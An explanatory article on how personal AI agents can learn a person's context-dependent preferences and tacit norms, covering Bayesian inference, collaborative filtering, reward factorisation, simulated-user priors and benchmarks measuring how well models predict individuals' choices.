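# How a personal AI agent learns an individual's context-dependent common sense

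## What is a person's own common sense, and why does an agent need it?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of one person, its principal. It may book the principal's flights, pay bills, answer email or pass on information. General knowledge of the world is not enough for most of these errands, because they also depend on details that the principal finds too obvious to mention and that someone else with the same errand would settle differently. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and an Amazon Scholar, calls knowledge of these details "subjective common sense".

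In the September 2025 Amazon Science essay *Scientific frontiers of agentic AI*, Kearns illustrates a person's own common sense with his habits around doors. He closes and locks the door when he leaves his car or house, unless he is only stepping outside to water the plants. At the office, he leaves his door open when he wants colleagues and students to know he is free to talk, and closes it without locking it when he needs to concentrate or take a call. Sometimes he leaves the room with the door open and valuables inside, because he trusts the people on his floor and will not be far away. He does all this almost by instinct, but can give a good reason for each choice.

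Other people have good reasons for other habits. A few weeks earlier, the reporter Rachyl Jones had described her own routine alongside Kearns's example in *The next AI breakthrough will be how well your agent knows you* (Jones, 2025). She writes that she always locks her apartment except when she is stepping out for a moment, and that she keeps her office door open while she works casually and closed while she focuses. Her doors and Kearns's would look alike on most days, but her exception for the home depends on how long she will be gone, while his (as he words it) depends on staying right outside. On a two-minute trip down the street, she might well leave her door unlocked when he would lock his.

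The door example matters for agents because much of digital life involves similar decisions about access. Kearns suggests replacing doors with "online accounts and services" and locks with passwords and other credentials. People share a Netflix or Spotify password with family or friends but would never share one for a bank account or medical records. Kearns himself might take less care over encrypting the files on his laptop than over files he stores in the cloud. An agent that holds someone's logins needs to act on distinctions like these. It also needs to respect how far the person trusts the agent itself, or somebody else's agent, with each resource, which has no counterpart in the door example.

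### Generic and subjective common sense

AI researchers have worked on common sense for decades, but nearly always on the kind that everyone shares. The textbook chapter *Automating Common Sense* defines it as the knowledge about the world that every schoolchild has, together with the methods for drawing obvious inferences from it. In the Institute for Experiential AI's *Giving AI Some Common Sense* (2024), Ron Brachman, who directs the Jacobs Technion-Cornell Institute, describes it more fully as broadly known, obvious, simple, practical, rooted in experience and mostly about mundane things. Kearns gives the example of a glass of water on a table. Nobody needs a lecture to learn that it is still a glass of water after being slid to the left, or that turning it upside down leaves the glass intact but makes the water a mess to clean up.

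Generic common sense is what almost anyone knows without being told. One early attempt to give it to machines was Cyc, a project whose work included writing commonsense facts into a database by hand. Later, the consumer internet produced so much text and so many pictures that neural networks (programs that adjust themselves to the patterns in examples) could learn many of these facts unaided. This worked because drinking glasses, for example, behave the same way in everyone's kitchen, so photographs taken by a million strangers all provide evidence about the same fact.

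Subjective common sense is what seems obvious to one person in a given situation, and only that person's life contains direct evidence of it. Kearns adds that these are things that "would make sense to most people if only they understood our contexts". A stranger who walks past an open, empty office with a laptop on the desk may think the owner careless. The open door becomes sensible once the stranger learns that the owner trusts everyone on the floor and is just down the hall. Such habits are personal but not arbitrary, so a system with good generic common sense might recognise one as reasonable once it has the relevant facts, even if it could never have guessed the habit beforehand.

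### A function from situations to actions

*Context* means the features of a situation that change what the person wants, such as place, company, purpose or time. For Kearns's office door, the context includes whether he wants visitors but not the colour of the door. A *preference* is a ranking of one outcome above another. People often have preferences that they cannot put into numbers. Kearns could not write down what legroom is worth to him, but he could choose between a middle seat on a long flight for $200 and a first-class seat for $2,000.

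A *tacit norm* is a rule that a person follows, or expects others to follow, without having stated it. Many of the norms that matter for agents concern information. Suppose Kearns's agent is dealing with an airline's booking agent. He would want it to mention when he might pay for an upgrade to business class, such as on an overnight international flight. He would not want it to mention his savings, debts or investments, even though these may well be related to what he would pay. Most people have never told a human assistant to keep such facts private, but they would be appalled if the assistant disclosed them.

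Finally, a *policy* is a mapping from situations to actions. Kearns uses the word for his door habits. In a simple model, one person's subjective common sense is a function *f* that takes a situation and returns an action. For Kearns, *f*(leaving the house for the day) = close and lock; *f*(stepping out to water the plants) = leave unlocked; *f*(in the office, glad of company) = open; and *f*(in the office, on a call) = closed but not locked. Another person has a different function for the same situations and available actions. For an agent, the function should return the action that the principal wants *the agent* to take, which is not always what the principal would do personally. For example, someone may send a blunt email to an old friend but want software to be more polite.

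The model is an idealisation, because people are inconsistent and in many situations have no settled view. It still shows why two more familiar ways of describing a person are inadequate.

One familiar description of a person is the profile, a set of facts such as their home address, frequent-flier number, employer, number of children and nut allergy. An agent needs such facts as inputs when it books a flight, but they don't determine which seat to buy. A list of tastes, the other familiar description, comes closer because it records what someone likes, but it leaves out when they like it. An agent that acted on "likes business class" would buy it for every one-hour domestic flight, which would be expensive. "Pays for business class on overnight international flights" includes the circumstances, so it is a small piece of a policy.

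Much of the technical literature starts from the profile end. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the field, describe one major family of methods as modelling the user through "relatively stable traits", characteristics and long-term preferences that stay informative across contexts. That is a sensible thing to store. But the interesting part of the door example is exactly what does *not* stay the same across contexts, and a summary such as "usually closes doors" would throw it away. (The survey does allow for some of this: its authors separate preferences about manner, such as tone and style of reasoning, which are often stable from task to task, from preferences about subject matter, which vary more with the context.)

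### Language models, agents and the software around them

Personal AI agents run on language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions, write and reason in ordinary language. Kearns describes a language model on its own as a chatbot "in a sandbox", where its errors stay on the screen until a person acts on them. An agent connects the model to tools, such as a browser, an email account or a means of payment, so the same error can become a sent message or a charge on a card.

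In their survey, Xu and colleagues model an agent as a loop. Each step starts with a situation *s*, which includes the user's request and whatever the tools have returned, and an internal state *h*, which holds what the agent has gathered so far. The agent's policy *π*(*a* | *s*, *h*) gives the probability that it takes action *a*. The action changes the situation, the agent updates *h*, and the loop repeats until the task ends. To make the agent personal, Xu and colleagues add a representation *p* of the user's preferences, so the policy becomes *π*(*a* | *s*, *h*, *p*). The same request can then lead to different actions for different people. The aim is a policy that scores as high as possible on average by the user's own standard of a good result.

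The notation makes the problem look easier than it is, because nearly all of the difficulty is in determining *p*. The agent can only estimate the person's preferences from data collected before the task (past interactions, feedback, known attributes) and signals during it, such as a correction or a telling delay. Xu and colleagues note that explicit preferences, which the user has stated, are often highly informative but sparse, so systems rely heavily on implicit ones, which they infer from behaviour. If subjective common sense is a function, *p* must capture a function too, which a list of adjectives about the user cannot do.

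An agent's *memory* is the information it keeps from one conversation to the next and draws on when something seems relevant. The *harness* is the software that surrounds a language model and manages its memory, tools and checks. If the model itself stays fixed, anything the agent learns about its principal has to be stored in the harness, as notes, rules or records that the model reads when it needs them. The model's "context window", which engineers often shorten to "context", is what it can read at one time. Context in the everyday sense is different, and an agent can misjudge it even with a person's entire history in its context window.

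### What a wrong guess can cost

By late 2026, personal AI agents are consumer products. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). On 2 December, OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working after the user closes the app (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). With permission it fills in saved passwords, and in the United States it can pay through a ChatGPT wallet. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a rival agent that sends email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates for the user and pays with a one-time card number. Muse is also meant to act on details the user has mentioned only once, for example by recalling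 friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations.

Both companies promise agents that do the work in a way that suits each user. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots "get things done your way". CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that at the launch Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared using one to delegating work to a chief of staff. That is a high standard, because a good chief of staff has usually spent months watching what the boss approves and what the boss sends back.

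The user approves every purchase that a Dot makes, and Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or buys something. Meta also runs a separate "Sentinel" agent beside Muse, which must approve anything Muse does that reaches the internet. These safeguards should stop many of the worst errors, but the agents still have to guess a good deal. Keverenge gives the example of a Dot that searches apartment listings against a budget and a list of must-haves. If it discards a flat that costs slightly too much but is two streets from the user's mother, the user gets no approval request, because discarding a listing doesn't require one. A user can also approve a mistake, for example by quickly confirming a pair of theatre tickets without noticing which card will be charged.

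The theatre tickets example comes from Kearns, who uses it to describe how a good agent would behave. The agent would make "obvious" decisions quietly on its own and check in when something was ambiguous, such as whether tickets bought on a business trip to New York belong on the personal or the work credit card. The answer may be unclear for one traveller but obvious for another who always takes clients to the theatre and would find the question a nuisance. An agent therefore needs some grasp of its principal's common sense even to know when to ask. A fixed rule of asking before every purchase avoids this difficulty, but it means asking everybody about everything they buy.

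### Kearns's two claims

Kearns writes that for subjective common sense, "a pure machine learning approach will likely not suffice", because there will not be enough data to learn one person's version from scratch. This is plausible, since the number of possible situations multiplies with every feature that matters, while one person supplies only a limited number of observations. But the claim applies only to learning about a person from scratch, which a modern language model never does. Kearns does not deny that an agent could learn a great deal about someone if it began with a good prior, meaning well-founded beliefs about people in general or about people like this one.

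Kearns also holds that the main difficulty is helping people articulate their subjective common sense and translate it into a formal language for their policies. He says good proposals for such languages already exist, along with methods for proving that a system which follows a specification behaves correctly. Current products fit this picture up to a point. OpenAI's Custom Rules feature, which appears in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), lets users set preferences by writing rules, but they still have to think of the rules themselves.

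Together, the two claims are rather discouraging. If the record of a person's behaviour is too thin to learn from, an agent could ask the person instead, but asking won't work well either if people struggle to say what they find obvious. Kearns seems less pessimistic. He told Jones that agents would "probably be a bit clunkier in the beginning", which suggests that the problem will ease with time. Jones expects agents to improve by monitoring people's habits until they can predict them, which still relies on behavioural data.

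Kearns supports neither claim with an experiment or a number. Both are a theorist's informed guesses about the future, and he says of the challenges in his essay that he has "probably got half of them wrong". Both can be tested. It would cast doubt on the data claim if an agent with no prior knowledge of people could watch someone for a few weeks and then choose correctly in situations it had never seen. If a model that already knew a lot about people could do this, the claim could still be true but would be much less important. It would cast doubt on the articulation claim if people could state their rules fully and accurately, but agents still applied them in the wrong places.

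## How can an agent infer a preference from a few observations?

Counting the possible policies shows where Kearns's doubt about data comes from. Suppose an agent has to learn when somebody locks the office door, and only four yes-or-no features could matter: whether the absence will be long, whether there are valuables in the room, whether colleagues are nearby and whether it is after hours. These features make 2⁴ = 16 situations. A policy picks "lock" or "don't lock" for each one, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible policies. If the agent treats all of them as equally likely, observing one situation teaches it nothing about the others. Even after it has seen 15 of the 16, two policies still fit, one that locks the door in the last situation and one that doesn't.

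If the person either does the same thing every time or goes by just one of the four features, only 10 policies are possible. Two are constant (always lock, never lock), and eight depend on one feature, since each of the four could be a reason to lock or a reason not to. The first observation rules out five of the 10, whatever it is, and well-chosen later ones cut the list to at most three, then two, then one, so four observations are enough. With ten features, there would be 1,024 situations, and an agent that assumed nothing would have to consider a number of policies that is 309 digits long. Assuming that the person uses at most one feature would reduce that to 22 policies, and five well-chosen observations would be enough to identify the right one.

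This saving requires observations that differ in the right ways, and an agent that only watches can't choose them. Someone who goes to lunch at 12:30 every day shows the agent the same situation about 200 times a year. The assumption that only one feature matters also has to be true. Kearns leaves his office open with valuables inside because he trusts the people on his floor *and* will not be far away, so his choice depends on two features. If any two features may matter, the number of candidate rules rises from 10 to 70, and the agent may need seven or more observations.

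### Weighing each observation

People are inconsistent, so one unlocked door shouldn't eliminate "always locks" outright. Bayesian updating deals with this by giving each hypothesis a probability and shifting the probabilities as observations come in. Say the agent starts with a probability of 0.7 that a colleague habitually locks his office, meaning on 90% of departures, and 0.3 that he doesn't, meaning that he locks it on only 10%. The agent then sees him leave three times without locking. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability of what happened if that hypothesis were true:

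- habitually locks: 0.7 × 0.1³ = 0.0007
- does not: 0.3 × 0.9³ = 0.2187

Dividing 0.0007 by the sum of the two gives about 0.3%. The probability that he habitually locks up had already fallen to 21% after he left once without locking up, and to 3% after the second time.

The calculation treats the three departures as separate pieces of evidence, but they amount to something closer to one if the colleague left the door open all morning for a technician. A more serious limitation is that updating only moves probability among the hypotheses on the list. Perhaps the colleague locks the door when he goes home but not when he goes for coffee. If all three departures were coffee runs, they are equally probable under this hypothesis and "rarely locks", so the ratio between the two does not change from the prior, even after a hundred more coffee runs. An agent that initially rated "rarely locks" three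 times as likely will still do so when the colleague leaves for the weekend.

### Choices, edits and leftovers

Much of the data on people's preferences consists of choices between two options, such as two answers from a chatbot. The usual way to learn from them is the Bradley–Terry model, which Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, apply to individual users. If *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) are the values that a person places on options *A* and *B*, then

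*P*(person chooses *A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)))

If two options have equal value to a person, the model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. If their values differ by one, the better option's probability is 73%, and if they differ by three, it is 95%. The agent looks for the values that make the person's actual choices most probable, so nobody has to state a number. If Kearns picks the $2,000 first-class seat over the $200 middle seat, the extra comfort is probably worth more than $1,800 to him on that flight, though the model allows for occasional mistakes.

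Other behaviour also reveals choices, though less plainly. Someone who rewrites an agent's draft email prefers the new version enough to spend effort on it. If they send the draft unchanged, the agent can infer only that no change seemed worth the effort. In both cases, the agent still doesn't know the reason. If the user deletes a joke from a message to a client, the problem may have been the client, the subject or the joke itself. A spoken correction such as "not that card" is more direct because it rules out an action and often names the right one, but it usually doesn't specify which other situations it applies to.

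The state of someone's room or file system results from many earlier choices. If invoices are in a separate folder for each client, somebody probably made the effort to sort them that way, so an agent should not re-sort them by date. An agent can infer very little from a downloads folder with 4,000 files, because disorder takes no effort. On a shared computer, someone other than the user may have done the sorting.

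Silence and consent can be weak evidence of a preference. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a user who ignores a suggestion may be rejecting it, but may also be distracted, in company or in no hurry. Their system still counts silence as a rejection, which they call a practical approximation. In *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023) describe a user who asks for the weather, gets a request for access to their contacts and agrees just to see the forecast. They cite research in which people ignored cookie banners 70% of the time and clicked on them for privacy reasons only 10% of the time. A person who minds sharing their data is almost as likely to give such a quick "yes" as one who doesn't, so in Bayesian terms it should barely change the agent's estimate.

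### Borrowing from similar people

This evidence accumulates slowly, so the agent's inferences depend heavily on its prior, which can come from other people's preferences. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many online recommendations, predicts what someone will like from the tastes of people who have agreed with them before. Serramia and colleagues proposed using it for norms too. If a device's user has never said whether an app may read their messages, the device can look at what users with similar privacy settings decided.

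*Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) uses a survey of 1,737 people to predict a person's privacy preferences from those of similar people. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it would be for a smart assistant to share a certain kind of data in a certain situation. To predict a missing rating, the program compared about 71 of the person's other ratings with everyone else's, found at least the five most similar people, and averaged their ratings for the missing item. Its predictions were off by 0.60 of a point on average, compared with 1.04 for predicting the whole population's average rating and 1.61 for guessing randomly.

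The program then turned clear predictions into norms that permitted or prohibited an action, and made no norm where the prediction was close to neutral. In a separate test, 47 people gave higher ratings to the norms the program predicted for them than to random norms, but the improvement closed only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect rating. A more useful result may be that the program could estimate its own reliability, because its predictions tended to be worse when the similar people disagreed. How similar those people were to the user made no difference to this estimate in the main test.

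Seventy-one answers are also a lot to ask of a new user, so some systems replace individual neighbours with a few typical users. *P-GenRM* (2026), for instance, clusters people's preferences and uses the refined centre of each cluster as a prior for new users who have given little feedback.

### A few weights per person

Reward factorisation assumes that people differ mainly in how much they care about the same few things. A "reward" here is a score for how good an answer or action is. Shenfeld and colleagues write one person's reward as a weighted sum,

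*r*(*y*) = *w*₁*φ*₁(*y*) + *w*₂*φ*₂(*y*) + … + *w*ₖ*φ*ₖ(*y*)

where each *φ* scores the answer *y* on one dimension, such as formality or brevity, and each *w* is the weight that this person gives to it. A neural network learns the scoring functions from many people's choices. For a new person, the agent only has to find the weights, and in one test more than about six of them added little. This is the same economy as in the locking example, since a short list of numbers replaces a huge space of possible tastes.

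The agent can also choose its questions. Shenfeld and colleagues' system asks the user to compare the pair of answers about which its current estimate is most uncertain. It performed as well with 15 of these comparisons as with more than 40 randomly chosen ones. The researchers then tested the system on 28 volunteers, using 15 choices from each person to learn their preferences and another 15 to evaluate the result. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to a standard one from GPT-4o 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). That is encouraging for so few choices, especially as the scoring functions came from simulated users. But the personalised answers were compared only with the standard ones, so some of the advantage may come from qualities that nearly all of the volunteers liked.

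When data is scarce, a personal estimate can predict someone's choices less accurately than a single model of everybody's taste. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on simulated people with very diverse tastes. For people who were not in the training data, Shenfeld and colleagues' method predicted 81.1% of choices, while the single shared model predicted 90.5%. Lee and colleagues represent each person as a probability distribution instead of a single set of weights. Someone who has made three choices gets a wide distribution, which narrows as more choices arrive, and uncertain estimates count less during training. This method predicted 95.1% of the new people's choices. On PRISM, a collection of real people's choices, its gain over the shared model was much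 smaller (61.8% against 60.1%, for people in the training data and new people combined).

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the agent's starting weights. For each user, the training procedure adjusts these weights on a few of that user's choices and tests the result on that user's other choices. It then changes the starting weights so that the next adjustment will work better. The best starting weights need not describe the average person, as long as a few observations can quickly adapt them to almost anyone.

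### Knowing why people do things

Both methods need choices from many people about the same sort of thing. A language model can also draw on its training text, which contains many people's explanations of their own behaviour. It can suggest a reason that would make someone's behaviour sensible, then infer what that reason implies in other situations.

An early demonstration was a robot that tidied rooms. In *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023), a person typed a few examples, such as that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. A language model condensed these into a rule (light-coloured clothes in the drawer, dark ones in the closet) and applied it to things the person had not mentioned. Without the rule, the four examples don't determine whether black socks go in the closet with the dark shirts or in the drawer with the other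 socks.

The researchers wrote 96 test scenarios, each with two examples for every shelf, drawer or other place. The table shows how often a version of GPT-3, now a very old model, put new objects where the person would want them.

| What the model had to go on | Correct for new objects |
|---|---|
| Common sense only, no examples | 45.6% |
| Examples, without a summary | 78.5% |
| Examples and its own summary | 91.2% |
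| A summary written by a human | 97.5% |

The first row roughly measures how well generic common sense works in a particular person's home. The model's choices were sensible but often differed from that person's. Summarising helped because it made the model state a general rule. An older version of GPT-3 tended to list the example objects in its summary instead, and it scored only 75.7% on new objects.

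In eight test scenarios with real objects, the robot put away 85.0% of the objects correctly. It failed when its cameras overlooked or misidentified objects and when it mishandled them. The language model always picked the right place for the category that the camera software reported. The accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the method of inferring a written rule from examples and applying it to new cases carries over to much stronger models. TidyBot's task was easier than Kearns's doors in one important way, because a shirt belonged in the same drawer every day, whoever was visiting. The robot therefore had to generalise over objects but not over circumstances.

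### From a population to one person

More recent systems learn the prior from a population and then adjust it to the individual. Collecting enough data from real people is slow and intrusive, so several groups simulate them instead. Xuan and colleagues started with 1,000 fictional people whose ages, jobs and regions match American census statistics. GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each person, then played that person while an assistant offered help at various moments. This produced about 100,000 examples showing whether the help was welcome and what would have been better. The researchers used them to train a model small enough to run on a phone.

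The training taught the model to recognise which kinds of preference were involved, such as timing, tone or how much control the user wanted to keep. After that, the model's weights stayed fixed. When a user complained, the system stored a small correction and added it to the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) from then on. The correction grew stronger with repeated complaints and faded without them.

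Before training, the small model's decisions to speak up or stay silent matched the simulated user's wishes only 14.0% of the time. Population training raised this to 81.7%. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the decision had only two options and, taking the 14.0% at face value, reversing every decision the untrained model made would have scored 86%. A better comparison is a model that Xuan and colleagues trained on the same people's preferred responses but without the kinds of preference, which scored 39.3%. Adapting to individuals then raised the score from 81.7% to 87.5%, so most of the benefit came from the prior learned in population training. Across the full set of simulated interactions, the gain from adapting was not statistically significant on unfamiliar activities.

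It is less clear whose preferences the prior describes. The assistant seems to have learned a fair amount about how GPT-4.1 simulates people, since its timing score dropped from 87.5% to 54.6% when Claude Sonnet 4 simulated the users instead, and to 40.4% when Llama 3.1 70B did. Going from 10 simulated people to 100 helped, but going from 100 to 1,000 did not, possibly because the extra people mostly repeated what the others had already expressed.

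Xuan and colleagues also showed 34 real people pairs of responses to everyday situations. The participants preferred the personalised response 62% of the time, even though the system had personalised it for the simulated people, not for them. This suggests that the prior includes some sensible assumptions about people in general, but it doesn't show that the system can learn what an individual wants. In a second test, the assistant adapted to the participants, who gave it higher ratings for trust and satisfaction than others gave a fixed version. The researchers rightly treat this result as descriptive, because the 34 people were spread over three groups.

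A system can also learn its prior from earlier users. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) simulated a maths tutor with six teaching styles, including rigorous proofs, worked examples and guiding questions. Students arrived one after another with 24 questions each. For every question, the tutor showed two answers in different styles and the student picked one. The system learned which mixtures of tastes were common among the students who had finished, and used this as its prior for the next student. This prior is similar to the 0.7 and 0.3 in the locking example, except that the system worked out both the hypotheses and their probabilities from its own records.

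The system described each student with seven numbers, one for each style and one for how closely the student followed a general judgement of which style suits which question. On topics and students that played no part in its design, it eliminated 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing two styles at random. This was a little over half the reduction possible with the best seven numbers for each student, chosen with hindsight. The students were again played by language models. Two of the researchers judged 204 of the same comparisons, and the simulation agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other.

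### The unusual person and the unusual reason

A prior reduces the number of observations an agent needs when the new person resembles the people it was based on. When the person differs from them, the agent needs extra observations to correct it. Suppose nearly everyone in the colleague's building locks up, so the agent starts with a 99% probability that he does too, instead of 70%. After he leaves the door unlocked once, the probability that he habitually locks it is still 92%. It falls to 55% after the second time and 12% after the third. The agent therefore makes more wrong guesses about him than about his neighbours, because his habit is different from theirs. If it had started with a probability of zero that he habitually leaves the door unlocked, no number of observations would have changed its estimate. Reward factorisation can unintentionally rule out a preference in the same way,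 because no choice of weights can express what a person cares about if none of the shared scoring functions measures it.

Cai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training. A system trained to minimize average error does best by serving the majority and neglecting people with unusual or complex needs. Their training procedure gives extra weight to the users the system currently predicts worst. This should help types of users who are rare in the training data, but not types who are absent from it.

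People can also be hard to predict because their answers depend so much on the situation. In the privacy survey, Serramia and colleagues looked at the 100 people whose answers varied most from question to question, and whose norms seem to depend most on context. For this group, the average error of predictions based on similar people rose from 0.60 to 0.75, partly because there were few similar people left to compare them with. That was still much lower than the error of 1.29 from using the population average.

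A prior about people's reasons can mislead an agent even when their behaviour looks ordinary. Suppose a woman with a stiff left knee needs the aisle on her left, so she has booked seat D on her last four flights, on planes where C and D are both aisle seats. A language model would naturally conclude that she likes the aisle, and an agent might then book C. Her bookings are some evidence against that conclusion, since someone who liked C and D equally would choose D four times in a row only one time in 16. But if the agent began with 99% on "any aisle seat" and 1% on "only D", the four bookings raise the probability of "only D" to just 14%, and it takes seven bookings to make it the likelier explanation. More bookings help here because the two reasons lead to different choices. If two reasons would produce the same behaviour in every situation observed so far, further observations of the same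 kind can't distinguish them.

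## How well do current models predict what a particular person prefers?

*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 54 language models could work out a person's preferences from their diary. For the benchmark, called JARVIS-Bench, volunteers logged their meals, work, errands, exercise, entertainment and sleep in a phone app, often adding a photo. The final dataset covers 42 people, who each kept a diary for 28 to 44 days. Each also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences in areas such as food, shopping, work and travel. The models had to pick the person's answer from four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

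GPT-6 Astra did best. Its score depended heavily on what it knew about the person:

| What the model had to go on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The questions only | 35.0% |
| The first 14 days of the log | 51.2% |
| The whole log | 55.0% |
| The whole log and a written profile | 58.9% |
| All of that and a summary of the person's survey answers | 73.2% |

Even without a log, GPT-6 Astra beat random guessing, presumably because some answers are more popular than others. The first two weeks of the log added 16 points to its accuracy, and the rest added only four. Across all 54 models, average accuracy rose from 34.8% without a log to 47.2% with the whole log, and the profile added another 3.5 points.

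The 73.2% is not a realistic estimate of what an agent could achieve, because a language model wrote the summary from the person's answers to the same 100 questions. The summary was deliberately vague and named no question or option, but GPT-6 Astra was still partly recovering answers from it rather than predicting them. Even so, it got more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

The 55.0% figure has a related problem, because about half the events in the logs never happened. People's records of their days had gaps, so the researchers had a language model fill them with extra events, based partly on the same vague summary. The model wrote clues to some of the answers into these events as ordinary behaviour, such as a late dinner.

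Zhang and colleagues reran the test on four models without the invented events. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 34.7% with no log and 49.1% with the full log. It scored 38.1% with only the real events, so the real events accounted for about three of the 14 points gained. Two of the other models also gained only three to five points from the real events, and the smallest model did worse with them than with no log. The researchers conclude that the invented events make the evidence denser rather than creating it. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with these figures, although the newest models might gain more from a real diary.

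The sample is also small and about three-quarters American. It excludes eight volunteers who did not confirm that their expanded log seemed like a plausible part of their life, and who may be among the people whose preferences models predict least well. The correct answers come from a survey, and what people say in a survey may not match what they do. For example, someone can sincerely say that they prefer cooking at home and still order in four nights a week.

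JARVIS-Bench has no outside human baseline either. Zhang and colleagues left one out because a stranger cannot know someone's preferences better than that person does. A stranger's score would still show how many of the answers a careful reader could work out from the log.

### Other areas of life, and when to help

An agent that has watched someone shop for a year may still know little about how they like to travel. Zhang and colleagues tested how well information about one area of life can substitute for information about another by deleting one kind of event at a time from the log. Deleting entertainment events lowered the scores of three versions of GPT-5 on leisure questions by an average of 12.8 points, so the rest of the log was a poor substitute. Deleting events about sleeping and waking lowered scores on daily routine questions by less than one point, because other entries already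 show roughly when someone gets up and goes to bed.

Questions that spanned several areas of life were the hardest. GPT-6 Astra got 67.1% of them right even with the summary of the survey answers. But all of these tests included the invented events, so the differences between areas may partly reflect where the language model placed clues.

The volunteers also marked moments when they would have liked an agent's help. Ten models, none of them among the strongest, tried to identify these moments among 254 logged events in the lives of 15 people. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of a model's offers that were welcome with the share of welcome moments it caught. The best model scored 70.5%, but a program that always offered help would have scored 61%, because people wanted help at 111 of the 254 events. Four of the ten models scored lower than that program when they read the log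 as text.

The highest-scoring model averaged only 45.1% when each person counted equally, so it apparently did well mainly for people with many events. The models' explanations of why someone wanted help matched the person's own reasons at most 40% of the time.

### How often people agree with themselves

Even an excellent model of someone would not score 100% on a test like this, because people don't always give the same answer twice. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

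On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time, and the model matched their original answers 68.85% of the time. The researchers therefore describe the simulations as 85% as accurate as the people themselves (68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85).

The retest score is a fair ceiling because nobody can blame an agent for missing an answer that the person would not have repeated. An agent can still score higher, though. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 90% of the time, with no pattern to the exceptions. Any two of their choices will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but an agent that always predicts tea will be right 90% of the time.

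Dividing by the retest score can also make a model look better than it is, because even a crude guess gets a fairly high ratio. In a later revision of the paper, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 survey answers as well as the interviews. It scored 72.8% against a retest score of 79.5%, a ratio of 0.92. Predicting the most common answer to every question would have scored 59.3%, a ratio of 0.75. The model's score was therefore about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to the retest score.

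That is still a considerable achievement, and looking up answers does not fully explain it. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentioned being enrolled in school probably had no supervisor at work.

The simulations were much worse at predicting what people would do with money. In five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share, predicting that everyone would make the average choice was off by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29. Simulations given the interviews did no better than those given a few demographic facts. Participants' own choices differed by only 0.21 between the two sessions, so there was room for improvement. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's tendency to play more rationally than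 people do. This result is probably more relevant than the survey scores to an agent that spends money on someone's behalf.

### Digital twins

Language models that simulate particular people in this way are often called digital twins. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested them on less familiar tasks. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other matters. Then 1,784 of the same people took part across 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

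Accuracy here depends on how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The correlation measures whether the twins differ from one another in the same way as the people do, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
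| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy over the demographic facts, but they improved the correlation. To show how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both. With more information, it might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each. An agent usually has to predict one person's preferences accurately, so ranking people more accurately is of limited use to it.

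In Bayesian terms, the twins gave too much weight to their prior. Their answers varied less than the people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the same model's answers without any information about the person than to the person's own answers. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not solve the problem, although the researchers did not test any of the late-2026 models.

These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, partly because the new studies had less in common with the material the twins had learned from. In an earlier test on better-known surveys and experiments, the same twins were 72% accurate, or 88% of the retest score. The correlations are not comparable either, because Park and colleagues' 2024 version correlated answers across questions for each person, and a model can score well on that measure just by predicting popular answers.

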